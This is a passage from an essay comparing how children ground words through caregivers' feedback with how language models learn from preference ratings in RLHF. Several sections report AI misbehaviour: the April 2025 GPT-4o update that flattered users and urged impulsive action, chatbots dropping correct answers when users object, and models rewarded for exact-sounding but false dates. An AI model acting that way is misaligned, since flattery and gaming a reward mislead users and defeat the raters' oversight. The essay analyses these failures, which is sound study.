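A baby who feels her mother's touch just after babbling can tell which sound caused it. Working out which part of one's behaviour led to a reward or penalty is called credit assignment, and it is harder for a model because a response of several hundred tokens usually gets a single score. Suppose a model writes a good answer about the siege of Constantinople but dates it to 1435. A careful rater prefers another answer, and the reward model later gives low scores to answers like this one, but the scores don't show that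 the date was the problem.

The simplest training method makes every token in a response more likely if the response scores above average, and less likely if it scores below. A low score therefore penalises "the" along with "1435". But "the" occurs in good answers as often as in bad ones, so over many responses its rewards and penalties roughly cancel out, while those for "1435" don't.

This averaging takes many responses. For example, the right date might add one point to the score, while everything else about an answer typically moves the score by three points in either direction. With ten answers for each date, the difference between the two averages would typically be off by about 1.3 points, which is more than the effect of the date. With 200 answers for each date, it would typically be off by only about 0.3 points, and the effect would be fairly clear. Using this many answers is practical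 because the reward model scores them, so no person has to read them.

Developers have found ways to speed this up. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains an additional network to estimate after each token what the final score will be. If the estimate falls from six points just before the date "1435" to four just after it, the algorithm attributes much of the low score to the date. Group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, doesn't use this network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, but every token in a response gets the same credit.

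Researchers can also collect finer feedback. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems. A reward model trained on such labels can score each step, so a mistake in the third line no longer counts against the first two.

A delay in feedback matters much less for a model's learning than for a baby's. A baby has to remember what she did, but a training program stores the exact tokens of a response and can make the same adjustment whether the score arrives after a second or a week. In RLHF, people even make their judgements before the model produces the responses those judgements help to reward, though the scores become less reliable as training makes the model's responses less like those the raters saw.

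### Whether speed or quantity can change what a word is about

Neither the lateness nor the rarity of feedback is a deciding difference. A critic who thought timing was decisive would have to say that words learned from late approval are tied only to that approval. Suppose a girl's parents are out all day, and every evening they watch a video of what she did and tell her which of her remarks were right. She would probably learn more slowly than other children, but "goat" would still be her word for goats. The same would be true if her parents commented on only one remark in a hundred.

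The critic might fairly reply that this girl's word is about goats because she sees goats, whatever her parents do, and that the example therefore shows nothing about what late or rare feedback can contribute. But on the teleosemantic view, the reason a state persisted matters, and the time the process took does not. A pigeon breeder who keeps only the whitest birds is selecting for whiteness whether she has ten birds or a thousand, though she will get white pigeons sooner with a thousand.

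This no longer holds when there is too little feedback. If the breeder kept one white bird once and then let all her birds breed freely, we would hardly say that she had selected for anything. Similarly, if raters compared a single pair of answers about the siege of Constantinople and the result barely changed the model, the internal states that produced those answers would have persisted without the feedback. The feedback would then have given those states no function, and if they were about the siege, it would be for some other reason, such as pretraining.

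Many subjects probably get no ratings at all. Forty thousand comparisons can cover only a small part of what a chatbot writes about, and there may be none on the siege of Constantinople. Ratings might still select states that help with dates or historical claims in general, and the model might use those states when it writes about the siege. But with so few ratings, the limit that Coelho Mollo and Millière place on their argument may exclude a great deal.

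Children, like models, often use words they have had no feedback on. A girl might learn "gnat" from a picture book and use it for years before anyone confirms or corrects it. A particular word can therefore lack any support from feedback in children as well as in models, so scarcity doesn't give the critic an objection that applies only to models.

Poor credit assignment is more of a threat because it can change which behavior feedback reinforces. Suppose the accurate answers in a set of ratings are nearly always full of exact dates and names. A single score for the whole answer rewards accuracy and exactness together, so a model could score well by producing exact dates whether or not they are true. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would reward the same combination. The ratings have to include answers that are exact but wrong, and raters have to mark them down. A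 child who hears "Good!" while naming a brick and balancing it on a tower has a similar problem, and she also needs occasions when she gets one right and the other wrong. An immediate correction such as "That's a goat" avoids most of this problem because it comes right after the wrong word. A model can reach the same result by averaging over many answers, as long as its raters can tell a wrong date from a right one.

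## How much one piece of feedback can say

Raters have to make thousands of comparisons partly because each one contains little information. A rater may think hard about the dates, tone and layout of two answers, but the developers record only which she chose. When a mother says "No, that's a goat, he's got horns", her child gets much more information from a single reply. If learners need that kind of detail to find out what their words apply to, the amount of information in each piece of feedback could be the deciding difference between children and models.

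### From choices to scores

To train a reward model, developers have to turn choices into scores. The usual method, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling, comes from a paper that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score, s, and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

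P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A wins half the time if the two scores are equal, about 73% of the time if it is one point ahead, and about 95% if it is three points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose raters care about two qualities, accuracy and pleasantness, each of which an answer either has (1) or lacks (0), and an answer's score is its accuracy plus 1.5 times its pleasantness. An accurate but blunt answer about Constantinople scores 1, and an inaccurate but pleasant one scores 1.5. The difference is −0.5, so raters prefer the accurate answer about 38% of the time.

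Nobody could work out from that 38% what the raters value, because raters with very different values would produce the same figure:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on pleasantness | Accurate and blunt beats inaccurate and pleasant | Accurate and blunt beats inaccurate and blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 38% | 73% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 38% | 95% |

The last column shows how more varied comparisons help. When both answers are blunt, pleasantness can't affect the choice, so the results show how much the raters care about accuracy. A reward model trained on many varied pairs can therefore separate the two qualities. Developers can also build pairs for this purpose. In one of Lambert's examples, a model describes the ocean twice, once with an instruction to use only lower case and once without. The pair differs mainly in whether the text obeys the instruction, which a program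 can check. He notes that in narrow areas like this, such pairs can work better than pairs judged for overall quality.

Even a reward model that has learned to distinguish accuracy from pleasantness gives the language model only their combined score. How much the raters' taste for pleasantness then harms accuracy depends on which answers the model can write. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give an answer that is accurate and pleasant, accurate and blunt, inaccurate and pleasant, or inaccurate and blunt. Under the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe, with β set to 1, the share of accurate answers rises from 50% to 73%, because the accurate and pleasant answer scores highest. But if the truth is unwelcome and the model can write only a blunt truth or a pleasant falsehood, the share falls from 50% to 38%.

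The formula also assumes that one score per answer can represent what raters want. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the mathematical support for this in 1947, proving that if a person's preferences meet a few conditions, she chooses as if she were maximising a single quantity. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Lambert thinks raters meet essentially none of the conditions. Their preferences change with the framing of the question, and can even be circular when the answers are complicated. If a rater prefers the thorough answer to the funny one, the funny one to the short one and the short one to the thorough one, no set of scores fits her choices.

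### "No" and "No, that's a goat"

We can use information theory to compare a rating with a parent's reply. Its unit, the bit, is the amount of information needed to tell which of two equally likely possibilities is true. With eight equally likely possibilities, it takes three bits, because halving eight three times leaves one.

A girl who knows eight animal names sees a goat and has no idea which one is right. She tries "doggie". If her mother answers "no", seven names remain, and the girl has gained log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. If her mother answers "No, that's a goat", one name remains, and she has gained 3 bits. A "yes" would also give her 3 bits, but a guess is right only one time in eight, so a plain yes or no gives her about 0.5 bits on average.

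A single comparison between two responses carries at most 1 bit of information, and usually less. If a judge picks the true answer 80% of the time, her choice gives about 0.3 bits about which answer is true. Other ratings can carry more. Some of the contractors who worked on InstructGPT ranked nine responses, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking could carry up to 18 bits. A choice on Anthropic's early eight-point scale could carry 3 bits, the same amount as a caregiver's correction "No, that's a goat".

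But the 3 bits in a mark on the scale narrow down how strongly the rater preferred one response, while the 3 bits in the mother's reply narrow down which animal is behind the fence. A count of bits ignores what the possibilities are, so it can't alone show whether feedback helps connect a word with the world.

### What children can tell from a reply

Few of the replies that children hear are as informative as "No, that's a goat". Most of the research on this is about whether adults reply differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) studied 40 mother-child pairs, ten at each age from two to five. As in Brown and Hanlon's earlier study, the mothers' explicit approval didn't depend on the children's grammar. But mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21% of ungrammatical sentences and only about 12% of grammatical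 ones.

This is a small difference for a child to learn from. If half of her sentences are ungrammatical, knowing whether her mother repeated a sentence gives her only about 0.01 bits of information about whether it was grammatical. This is why Marcus calculated that a child would need so many replies.

Demetras and colleagues found a clearer pattern in their four families by looking at more kinds of reply. On average, the mothers explicitly approved about 15% of what their children said and corrected about 3%, but neither response reliably indicated whether a sentence was grammatical. Clarification questions made up about 26% of replies, and about 50% simply continued the conversation. All four mothers were most likely to continue the conversation after a well-formed sentence, and three of them were most likely to ask a question after an ill-formed one. Exact repetitions also tended to follow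 well-formed sentences.

A child who notices such a pattern might learn that something was wrong, but not what it was. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges whether each of the mothers' indirect replies was about meaning, grammar or the way the child was using the sentence. They couldn't decide reliably, although they could recognise errors of pronunciation, such as "evelator". When a boy said "hat" and his mother asked "She has a hat on?", she might have been unsure what he wanted, which thing he meant or how the word fitted into a sentence. The boy couldn't tell which from her question, just as a low score doesn't identify what was wrong with a model's response.

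Some of the questions were also misleading. One mother queried 28% of her daughter's well-formed sentences. Her daughter was well behind the most advanced child, whose mother very rarely did this, but with only four children, this could easily be a coincidence.

Reformulations are more informative because they contain the correct form. *Conversation et Reformulation dans l’Acquisition du Langage* reports that adults reformulate 40–60% of children's errors before the age of three and a half. In one of its examples, a two-year-old says that a lorry has "neus". The mother answers that yes, it has "pneus" (tyres), saying the word twice for emphasis, and the child repeats it correctly. Her reply confirms that the child was right about the lorry and supplies the missing sound.

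The article distinguishes this kind of exchange, in which the adult briefly interrupts the conversation to check what the child means, from embedded corrections, in which the adult uses the right form in her next remark. Adults use embedded corrections only when the child has used a wrong form, but they can also use a check to supply something the child left out. Chouinard and Clark found that adults reformulated more often for younger children, who make more errors.

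Estimates of how often adults correct children differ partly because researchers count different things. In the transcripts of two American children, Adam and Eve, only a small proportion of adults' replies to grammatical errors were corrective, and the corrections seem to have stopped while the children were still making some of those errors.

### Whether children use the difference

Even a reply that contains the right form helps only if the child recognises it as a correction. According to Morgan and colleagues, she would have to remember her own sentence, compare it with the adult's and then work out which rule to change. If she says "What that can do?" and hears "What can that do?", she has two versions of the question but no explanation of why "can" moved.

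Saxton (1997), in *The Contrast Theory of Negative Input*, argued that the timing of the reply solves much of this problem. When the adult's form comes straight after the child's, the child can hear that they conflict and has a reason to reject her own. To test this, he taught 36 children with an average age of five the past tenses of six invented irregular verbs. The children heard the irregular form sometimes just after getting it wrong and sometimes without having made an error. They used the correct form more often, and repeated their mistakes less, when they had heard it just after an error.

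That experiment measured only immediate effects. In 1998, Saxton and three colleagues reported that the advantage lasted for several weeks. The results from everyday conversation were weaker. In 2005, Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway published a study of twelve two-year-olds, each recorded twice, twelve weeks apart. Corrections were associated with later improvement for only three of the 13 kinds of grammatical error they examined, but hearing the correct forms at other times didn't predict improvement for any of them.

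These experiments suggest that children can learn more from a correction than from just hearing the right form, at least for some kinds of error. Morgan and colleagues' transcripts give good reason to doubt that this is true for every kind. Either way, a child who says "goed" is already talking about going, so the dispute is about how she learns the form of a word, not what connects it with the world. A correction like "That's a goat" is more directly about what a word refers to, and it is easier to use because the right word is so obviously different from the wrong one.

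### Giving models more than one score

Developers can also give models richer feedback than a choice between two responses. Lambert lists several alternatives, including marking particular words as good or bad and writing a critique. He says these provide more information but are harder to collect, and that few developers use them extensively. Even simple comparisons are expensive. A typical contract for human data costs around $500,000, and developers discard much of the first few batches while they work out what to ask for.

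One option is to rate each quality separately, as Coyne recommends. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 collection, raters gave each response separate marks for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate marks make it easier to see why a response did well. Zhilin Wang and colleagues at Nvidia then collected ordinary choices between the same responses to compare the two kinds of feedback fairly. In results they presented in 2025, neither kind was clearly better for training a reward model to predict which response people would prefer, and the best model used both.

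Rubrics have produced larger gains. A rubric lists what an answer to a particular question should include, such as telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, and what it should avoid. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and scientific questions. Another language model marked its answers, either against a rubric or by giving an overall grade. Rubrics improved results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by up to about 30% relative to overall grades. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so training with them resembled the test. On a multiple-choice science test, the gain was about 7%.

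Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) did something similar with checklists drawn from each user's instructions. In their comparison with training on ordinary reward models, only the checklists improved the model on all five tests. The gains included 4 and 6 points on two tests of following instructions.

Both projects combined the marks for the separate items into a single score before giving it to the model, so the model still couldn't tell which item it had failed. It improved because the score was more accurate, since a judge who has to check for particular facts is less likely to reward an answer for sounding good.

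Language models can learn from feedback on part of an answer. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues (2023) had people mark which sentences in an answer contained factual errors, and separately mark irrelevant passages and missing information. Training on these marks produced answers with fewer factual errors than training on choices between whole answers. Hanyang Wang and colleagues (2025) used written critiques, matching each phrase of a critique with the words it refers to and rewarding or penalising those words. Models trained this way did better at summarising, programming and answering questions than models trained on a single score.

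A model can also read a critique and try again. Angelica Chen, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues (2024) had people explain what was wrong with a model's programs. A second model used the explanations to repair the programs, and the first then trained on the repaired versions. This raised the share of basic programming problems it solved at the first attempt by about 10 percentage points. Training on these repairs also worked better than training on repairs that people had written.

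In 2025, Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues studied models that had stopped improving on mathematics problems when their only feedback was a score. Given written critiques, the models could solve some of the problems they had repeatedly got wrong. Training on these corrected solutions as well as on scores raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average.

Jonas Hübotter and colleagues (2026) turned one comment into feedback on every token. Their method shows the model its failed attempt together with a comment, such as an error message, and recalculates the probability of each token in the attempt given that comment. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities. If the comment is that the date "1435" is wrong, "1435" becomes much less probable, while the probability of "the" hardly changes. On programming and scientific problems, this gave higher accuracy than training on a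 single score, with fewer attempts.

The last three methods work only if the model can already use language. A comment that "the date is wrong" lowers the probability of "1435" only if the model can treat "1435" as that date. Written feedback can therefore refine a connection between words and things, but using it to explain how a model got its first such connections would be circular. A parent's explanation, such as "he's got horns", likewise helps only a child who already knows what horns are.

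### Truth in one number, taste at length

We can consider whether the richness of feedback matters for grounding by separating it from what the feedback depends on. Suppose one girl's parents hold up a green card whenever she says something true and a red card whenever she says something false, and otherwise never respond to her speech. Another girl's parents respond at length to everything she says, but only comment on how charmingly she says it. If she called an animal a goat, they would say exactly the same thing whether it was a goat or a dog.

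Each card gives the first girl very little information, but all of it depends on how things are in the world. An internal state that helps her tell goats from dogs will get her more green cards, so the cards can help select that state for carrying information about goats. The commentary from the second girl's parents can't do this, however detailed, because a state that tracks goats never gets her better comments. If they slipped and said "what a sweet name for a goat", she would learn something, but only because the remark depended on the goat as well as on their taste.

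Similarly, a model whose single score depends only on the truth of its answers gets better support for grounding than one that receives pages of comments on its prose. If the score only penalised falsehoods, though, the model could do well by saying almost nothing. The judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example avoid this by also rewarding true content. They still give only one choice per pair, which is about as little information as feedback can contain.

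A score usually combines truth with taste, but a state can still have the function of tracking truth, even though the training never rewarded truth by itself. Evolution works in the same way. An animal's eyes, heart and camouflage all affect how many offspring it leaves, but they have different functions because each contributes in its own way. In the example with two qualities, a state that gets the date right adds one point whether the answer is pleasant or blunt, and a state that makes the tone friendlier adds 1.5 points whether the date is right or wrong. The first state persists because of the date and the second because of the tone, even though the model only receives the total.

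Preference ratings can distinguish between two qualities, such as accuracy and the use of exact dates, only if those qualities vary separately in the responses being compared. If they don't, richer feedback would help tell them apart, but so would more varied comparisons.

### Whether a reply has to name the right answer

Some critics might argue that "no" can only teach a child what a word doesn't apply to, and that she needs to hear something like "That's a goat" to learn what a word does apply to. If so, a rating would be the wrong kind of feedback, however accurate it was.

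That is correct for a word the child has never heard. No number of red cards would lead her to "goat" if the word wasn't among those she might try. But once she knows a word, a yes or no can teach her where it applies. If she calls a spaniel, a goat, a poodle and a fox "doggie", and gets green cards for the two dogs and red cards for the other animals, she learns something about the word's limits without hearing another name.

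Naming is also more ambiguous than it seems. In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean a part of a rabbit or a stage in a rabbit's life. Similarly, when a child who doesn't know the word "goat" hears "That's a goat", "goat" could mean the horns, the colour or anything with four legs. She needs to hear or try the word in other situations to rule these out, and a simple yes or no helps her do that.

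A pretrained model already has the vocabulary to produce both "1453" and "1435" after "Constantinople fell in", so a rater who picks one over the other doesn't need to supply a new word. But she can only choose among the answers the model gives. If it offers 1435 and 1503, her choice can't lead it straight to 1453, and if it never produces 1453, ratings alone can't reward that answer. A written correction could supply the date at once. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for telling the model facts it would never have produced by itself, just as red cards are a poor substitute for saying "goat" to a child who has never heard the word.

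## Whether the learner can see what the feedback is about

A "yes" contains very little information, but a child can often learn more by looking at what it refers to. If she says "ball" and her mother answers "yes, ball", she can see the ball, squeeze it and roll it away, and she can see that her mother is looking at it too. A model trained only on text has a prompt, its own response and a score. The repaired objection was about what the approver can perceive. Critics could instead argue that the deciding difference is what the learner can perceive, because a learner with her own evidence can check the approval against it.

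### Attending to the same thing

Tomasello and Farrar (1986), in *Joint attention and early language*, filmed 24 children with their mothers at 15 and 21 months and identified the episodes in which both attended to the same object, such as a toy they were playing with. During these episodes, mothers used shorter sentences and conversations lasted longer. Children tended to have larger vocabularies at 21 months if their mothers more often named what the child was already attending to, and smaller ones if their mothers more often named something else to redirect the child's attention. Nothing the researchers measured outside these episodes was related to the children's language.

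Children who are quick with words may be easier to follow, so Tomasello and Farrar also ran an experiment. An adult tried to teach ten 17-month-olds new words. The children learned a word better when they were already attending to the object than when the adult used the word to redirect their attention to it. The sample was small, but the result may help explain why a correction like "that's a goat" works well, since the child is usually already looking at the goat.

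A shared scene can still leave it unclear what a parent is talking about. Trueswell et al. (2016) showed adults muted clips from 6.2 hours of home video of 56 parents with children aged 14 to 18 months and asked them to guess which noun the parent had said. The clips were highly ambiguous. The scene can also make feedback harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that a parent may be reacting to a mispronounced word, or to a word that doesn't fit what parent and child can both see, as well as to the grammar. Studies that use only transcripts may therefore underestimate how hard credit assignment is for children.

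### Following the speaker's eyes

Adults also name things that a child isn't looking at, so a child who linked every word with whatever she was looking at would often be wrong. In 1991, Dare Baldwin taught new words to 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months. Sometimes the experimenter looked at and named the toy that the infant was looking at, and sometimes a different one. The infants learned the words in the first case. In the second, they showed no tendency to link the word with the toy they had been looking at.

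Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, repeated the comparison with 48 infants in three age groups. Half later heard questions like "Where's the peri?" and the other half heard "Where's the one you like?", to check that the infants weren't just choosing a favourite. At 14 to 15 months, infants didn't reliably learn the word even when the experimenter named the toy they were looking at. Only those aged 18 to 19 months chose correctly when the experimenter had named a different toy.

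*Grounding Word Learning in Space* describes another of Baldwin's tasks, in which children couldn't see either toy when they heard the word. The experimenter showed each child two new toys, one on each side of a table, and then hid them in separate buckets. The experimenter looked into one bucket and said "Modi!", but took the toy out of the other bucket first. When later asked for the modi, children reliably chose the toy from the bucket the experimenter had looked into. *Grounding Word Learning in Space* offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require the children to have worked out what the experimenter meant. Each toy had its own side of the table, so they could have linked the word with a side and the side with a toy.

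Whether the speaker is attending to the object with the child also seems to matter. In a study by Baldwin and colleagues, children heard a new word either from an adult who was attending to an object with them or from a hidden adult who seemed to be on the phone. They appeared to learn the word only when the adult was attending with them. *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition* made a similar comparison with two-year-olds. When asked to point, they chose the right object only if the adult had been attending with them, but they looked at the right object in both cases. Hearing a word while seeing a thing may therefore create some link between the two, as it did for the network that Vong and colleagues trained on one child's recordings, but children seem to need more than that before they will use the word to answer someone.

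These findings show that a one-and-a-half-year-old can use an adult's gaze to work out which thing the adult is talking about. A model trained only on text has no similar cue to what a rater had in mind. Because the findings are about how children learn, they don't settle Davidson's question of whether a second person is needed for a word to be about anything.

### Noticing a wrong name

A child who can see an object can also notice when someone gets its name wrong. *Social Inference May Guide Early Lexical Learning* (Tripp, Feldman and Idsardi, 2021) describes an experiment that Koenig and Echols published in 2003. Infants of 16 months saw slides of a chair, a duck, a cat, a ball and a shoe. A person sitting beside them named each one ("That's a..."), either always correctly or always incorrectly, such as "shoe" for the cat. Infants who heard wrong names looked longer at the speaker and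 at the parent whose lap they were sitting on. When a loudspeaker in the same place gave the names instead, wrong names did not significantly change how long the infants looked at it.

Tripp and colleagues explain this by how much the infants could learn about the speaker. Suppose an infant is 80% sure that an adult knows the right words but only 15% sure that a loudspeaker does, and that a speaker who knows the words never gives a wrong one. A single wrong name then proves that the speaker doesn't know them. The infant gains log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits, from the adult's mistake, but only log₂(1/0.85), or about 0.2 bits, from the loudspeaker's.

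The infants may just have been puzzled, without judging the adult unreliable. But their reaction depended on whether the word fitted the picture, and nobody had told them when it didn't.

Older children act on such mistakes. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In one, children heard one speaker name things correctly and another name them incorrectly, and then heard the two give different names for something new. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and to accept her answer, but three-year-olds didn't. Both ages preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who didn't.

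*Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) describes a later version of the experiment that made the difference between the speakers easier to notice. Each speaker stayed in the same place, the experimenter repeated what they said, and the children heard one make four mistakes and the other name four objects correctly. Three-year-olds then showed some ability to keep track of who was accurate. The paper also reports that four- and five-year-olds trusted a familiar teacher less after she had made mistakes, which suggests that children could become more sceptical of their own parents in the same way.

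In other experiments, young children seem much more trusting. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was, either by telling them the wrong place or by putting an arrow on it. All of them searched there at first. Those who saw the arrow quickly learned to look in the other place, but those who were told continued to believe her. According to *Epistemology for Beginners*, three-year-olds have kept trusting a deceptive speaker for as many as ten trials in a row.

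Even older children sometimes learn from speakers they have reason to doubt. In *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity*, Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026) taught new words to 24 children aged four to seven. The children remembered new names for unfamiliar objects whether or not the speaker had been accurate before. They did poorly when a speaker gave a new name to something they could already name, perhaps because the new name conflicted with the one they knew.

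### Approval that can be wrong

In the experiment most relevant to approval, Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004), in *The ontogenesis of trust*, found that most four-year-olds trusted a speaker who had been right before, but ignored her when she contradicted what they had seen.

Children can also remember what someone said without accepting it. In a 2009 study by Sabbagh and Shafman, which Banerjee and Gangopadhyay review, four- and five-year-olds heard new names for objects from a speaker who knew the names or from one who didn't. When asked "Which one did I say is the modi?", they chose correctly for both kinds of speaker. When asked which one "is called" a modi, they tended to choose the object that the knowledgeable speaker had named.

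Approval can be mistaken, just as a name can. Suppose a girl holds up an onion and says "apple", and her mother, who is on the phone, says "yes, lovely". The girl then bites into the onion. If she had only her mother's approval to go on, she would have learned that onions are apples. Because she can taste the onion, she can treat the "yes" as testimony that is usually right but was wrong this time. On the teleosemantic view, the taste can also help give her internal states a function, whatever her mother says.

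A learner's words can be grounded even if she cannot distrust people. A three-year-old who believes nearly everything she hears still means goats by "goat". Having evidence other than approval might matter, whether or not she ever uses it to doubt anyone. The critic would then be assuming that if a learner has no other evidence about what words name, the words she learns from approval are tied only to approval.

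This version of the argument is stronger than the ones about timing and quantity. A girl whose parents respond to her speech only in the evening would obviously still be talking about goats. It is much less obvious that a girl would be if she had only ever received words and praise, and had never seen, touched or tasted anything. But what other people say about goats is also a kind of evidence, and pretraining gives a model a great deal of it.

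### What a model knew before the ratings

Pretraining can limit the effect of a mistaken rating, because in the idealised training that Shapira and colleagues describe, a response's final probability depends on its earlier probability as well as its reward. Suppose a pretrained model gives 1453 as the date Constantinople fell 95% of the time and 1435 the other 5%. Raters wrongly favour 1435, so it earns one point more reward than 1453. After training with β set to 1, the model still answers 1453 about 87% of the time. The two dates become equally likely only when the reward for 1435 is about three points higher.

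Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The pretrained model serves as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. In this respect, a rating is like testimony that a learner weighs against what she already knows.

A four-year-old trusts a speaker less after hearing her call a ball a shoe. In training on human preference ratings, the developers use a parameter, β, to set how much weight the ratings get relative to what the model learned earlier, and that weight doesn't fall when the two conflict. If raters got a hundred dates wrong, their rating of the next one would count just as much. Developers can remove careless raters, but then the developers, not the model, are judging who is reliable.

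Pretraining also protects a model better from a rater's individual slips than from mistakes that many people share. A child who has heard from her parents and read in her books that all spiders have six legs can still count the legs on the next spider she finds, but a text-only model can only check the claim against more text.

Even when ratings change a model's answers, they may leave its earlier information in place. The chatbots that Sharma and colleagues tested often gave up a correct answer as soon as a user objected. They had just given the right answer, so they presumably still had the information. They were a little like the children who could say which object the speaker had called a modi without accepting that it was one, except that the chatbots went along with the speaker.

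### Pictures, tools and robots

Many models now take in more than text. A rater and a model can both be given the same photograph of a goat, for example, which is closer to the scene at the fence than a question about Constantinople is. In 2023, Tianyu Yu and colleagues had people correct the parts of a model's descriptions that didn't match the pictures. Training on about 1,400 of these corrected descriptions reduced the model's rate of invented details by 34.8%. The people based their corrections on pictures the model also had, though neither they nor the model could move around the scene to check what a picture didn't show.

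A chatbot that can use tools can also get evidence while it works. If it writes a program and runs it, an error message can show that the program doesn't work, however convincing it would look to a rater. Whether this affects what the model's states are about depends on training. If training rewards only how good the final answer sounds, a model could do well while ignoring its search results. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that it isn't clear which part of such a system would do the representing: the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, or the process of using tools over time.

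They don't think attaching a language model to a robot is enough either. If the model just turns requests into commands for the robot, it gains no new ability to refer to things just because another part of the system moves. They see more promise in robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series, which developers train on images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its movements. At least some of the model's internal states then persist because they help it choose actions that succeed.

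Physical Intelligence went further with π*0.6, announced in November 2025, which also learned from its own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. The company labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and people sometimes took control of the robot to correct it. Such a label contains no more information than a preference rating, but the robot's cameras and a person watching can both detect whether a shirt is folded, so the feedback is about something the learner can see.

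A critic who thinks models lack grounding because they don't share a scene with their evaluators would have to make an exception for such a robot, though perhaps not for everything it says. Success at folding selects internal states that help the robot handle shirts, but these ground the word "shirt" only if the robot also uses them when it processes the word. We could also learn little from the robot about a chatbot that has never had a body or a camera.

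### Users who rate their own conversations

Ratings might improve if they came from people who were in the situation themselves, such as chatbot users rating the answers to their own questions. Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. A woman who asks whether to resign from her job knows her savings, her boss and how tired she is, but a paid rater knows only what is in her prompt.

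OpenAI used ratings of this kind in an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

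OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. It said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI thought that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the model's sycophancy, so the case isn't a clean test of the effect of users' ratings. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

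Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers felt the model was slightly "off", but that the company released it after good results from A/B tests, which compare how users respond to different versions.

Being in the situation didn't guarantee that these users could see the relevant facts. The woman who asks about resigning does so because she doesn't know how it would turn out. When she gives the answer a thumbs-up, she knows that it encouraged her, but not whether it was right. The model has even less information, since it has only her description of her job. At the fence, by contrast, the mother and child can both see the goat. The repaired objection therefore has to require that the approver's approval depend on the facts in question, not just that she be part of the situation.

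If the woman follows bad advice and resigns, she may find out six months later that it was a mistake, long after she gave her thumbs-up. A father who asks for the ball and gets a brick knows at once, and his son can see the brick too. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would let some of an answer's consequences affect its rating. But a user can stay satisfied with a false answer for years if she never has to act on it.

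## Whether the evaluator can check what is said

An evaluator's ability to check whether a statement is true bears more clearly on grounding than the frequency or detail of feedback. This is because approval can select internal states for tracking the world only if it depends on how the world is. The best-known evidence that parents' approval does depend on the world comes from a study of grammar.

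### Approval that followed the facts

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested an idea they took from Skinner, that parents teach grammar by approving of grammatical sentences. They used transcripts of Adam, Eve and Sarah, three American children whom Brown's group at Harvard had recorded at home. They sorted the children's sentences into well-formed and ill-formed, and looked at what the parents said next. They counted replies such as "That's right" and "Very good" as approval, and those such as "That's wrong" as disapproval.

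The parents' approval did not depend on grammar. Pinker (1995), in *Language Acquisition*, adds that Brown and Hanlon also found that parents understood well-formed questions no better than badly formed ones.

Approval depended on whether the child was right, not on grammar. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother answered "That's right". Sarah's "There's the animal farmhouse" was grammatical but drew disapproval because the building was a lighthouse. So did Adam's remark that Walt Disney aired on Tuesday, because the programme was on another day. Brown and Hanlon found it slightly paradoxical that this training usually produces adults who speak very grammatically but aren't especially truthful.

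Eve's mother had to work out what "He a girl" meant before she could agree with it. A parent's approval therefore depends on both the facts and what she thinks the child is claiming.

The main criticism of Brown and Hanlon's study, made by Demetras and colleagues, is that it counted only explicit approval and disapproval, and only in the reply immediately after the child's sentence. Wider coding revealed the faint signals about grammar in parents' repetitions and questions, but it didn't overturn the finding about truth. When Alex, a boy in one of the four families that Demetras and colleagues studied, said "orange juice", his mother answered "No", and then "That one's not orange." Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues also confirmed Brown and Hanlon's result.

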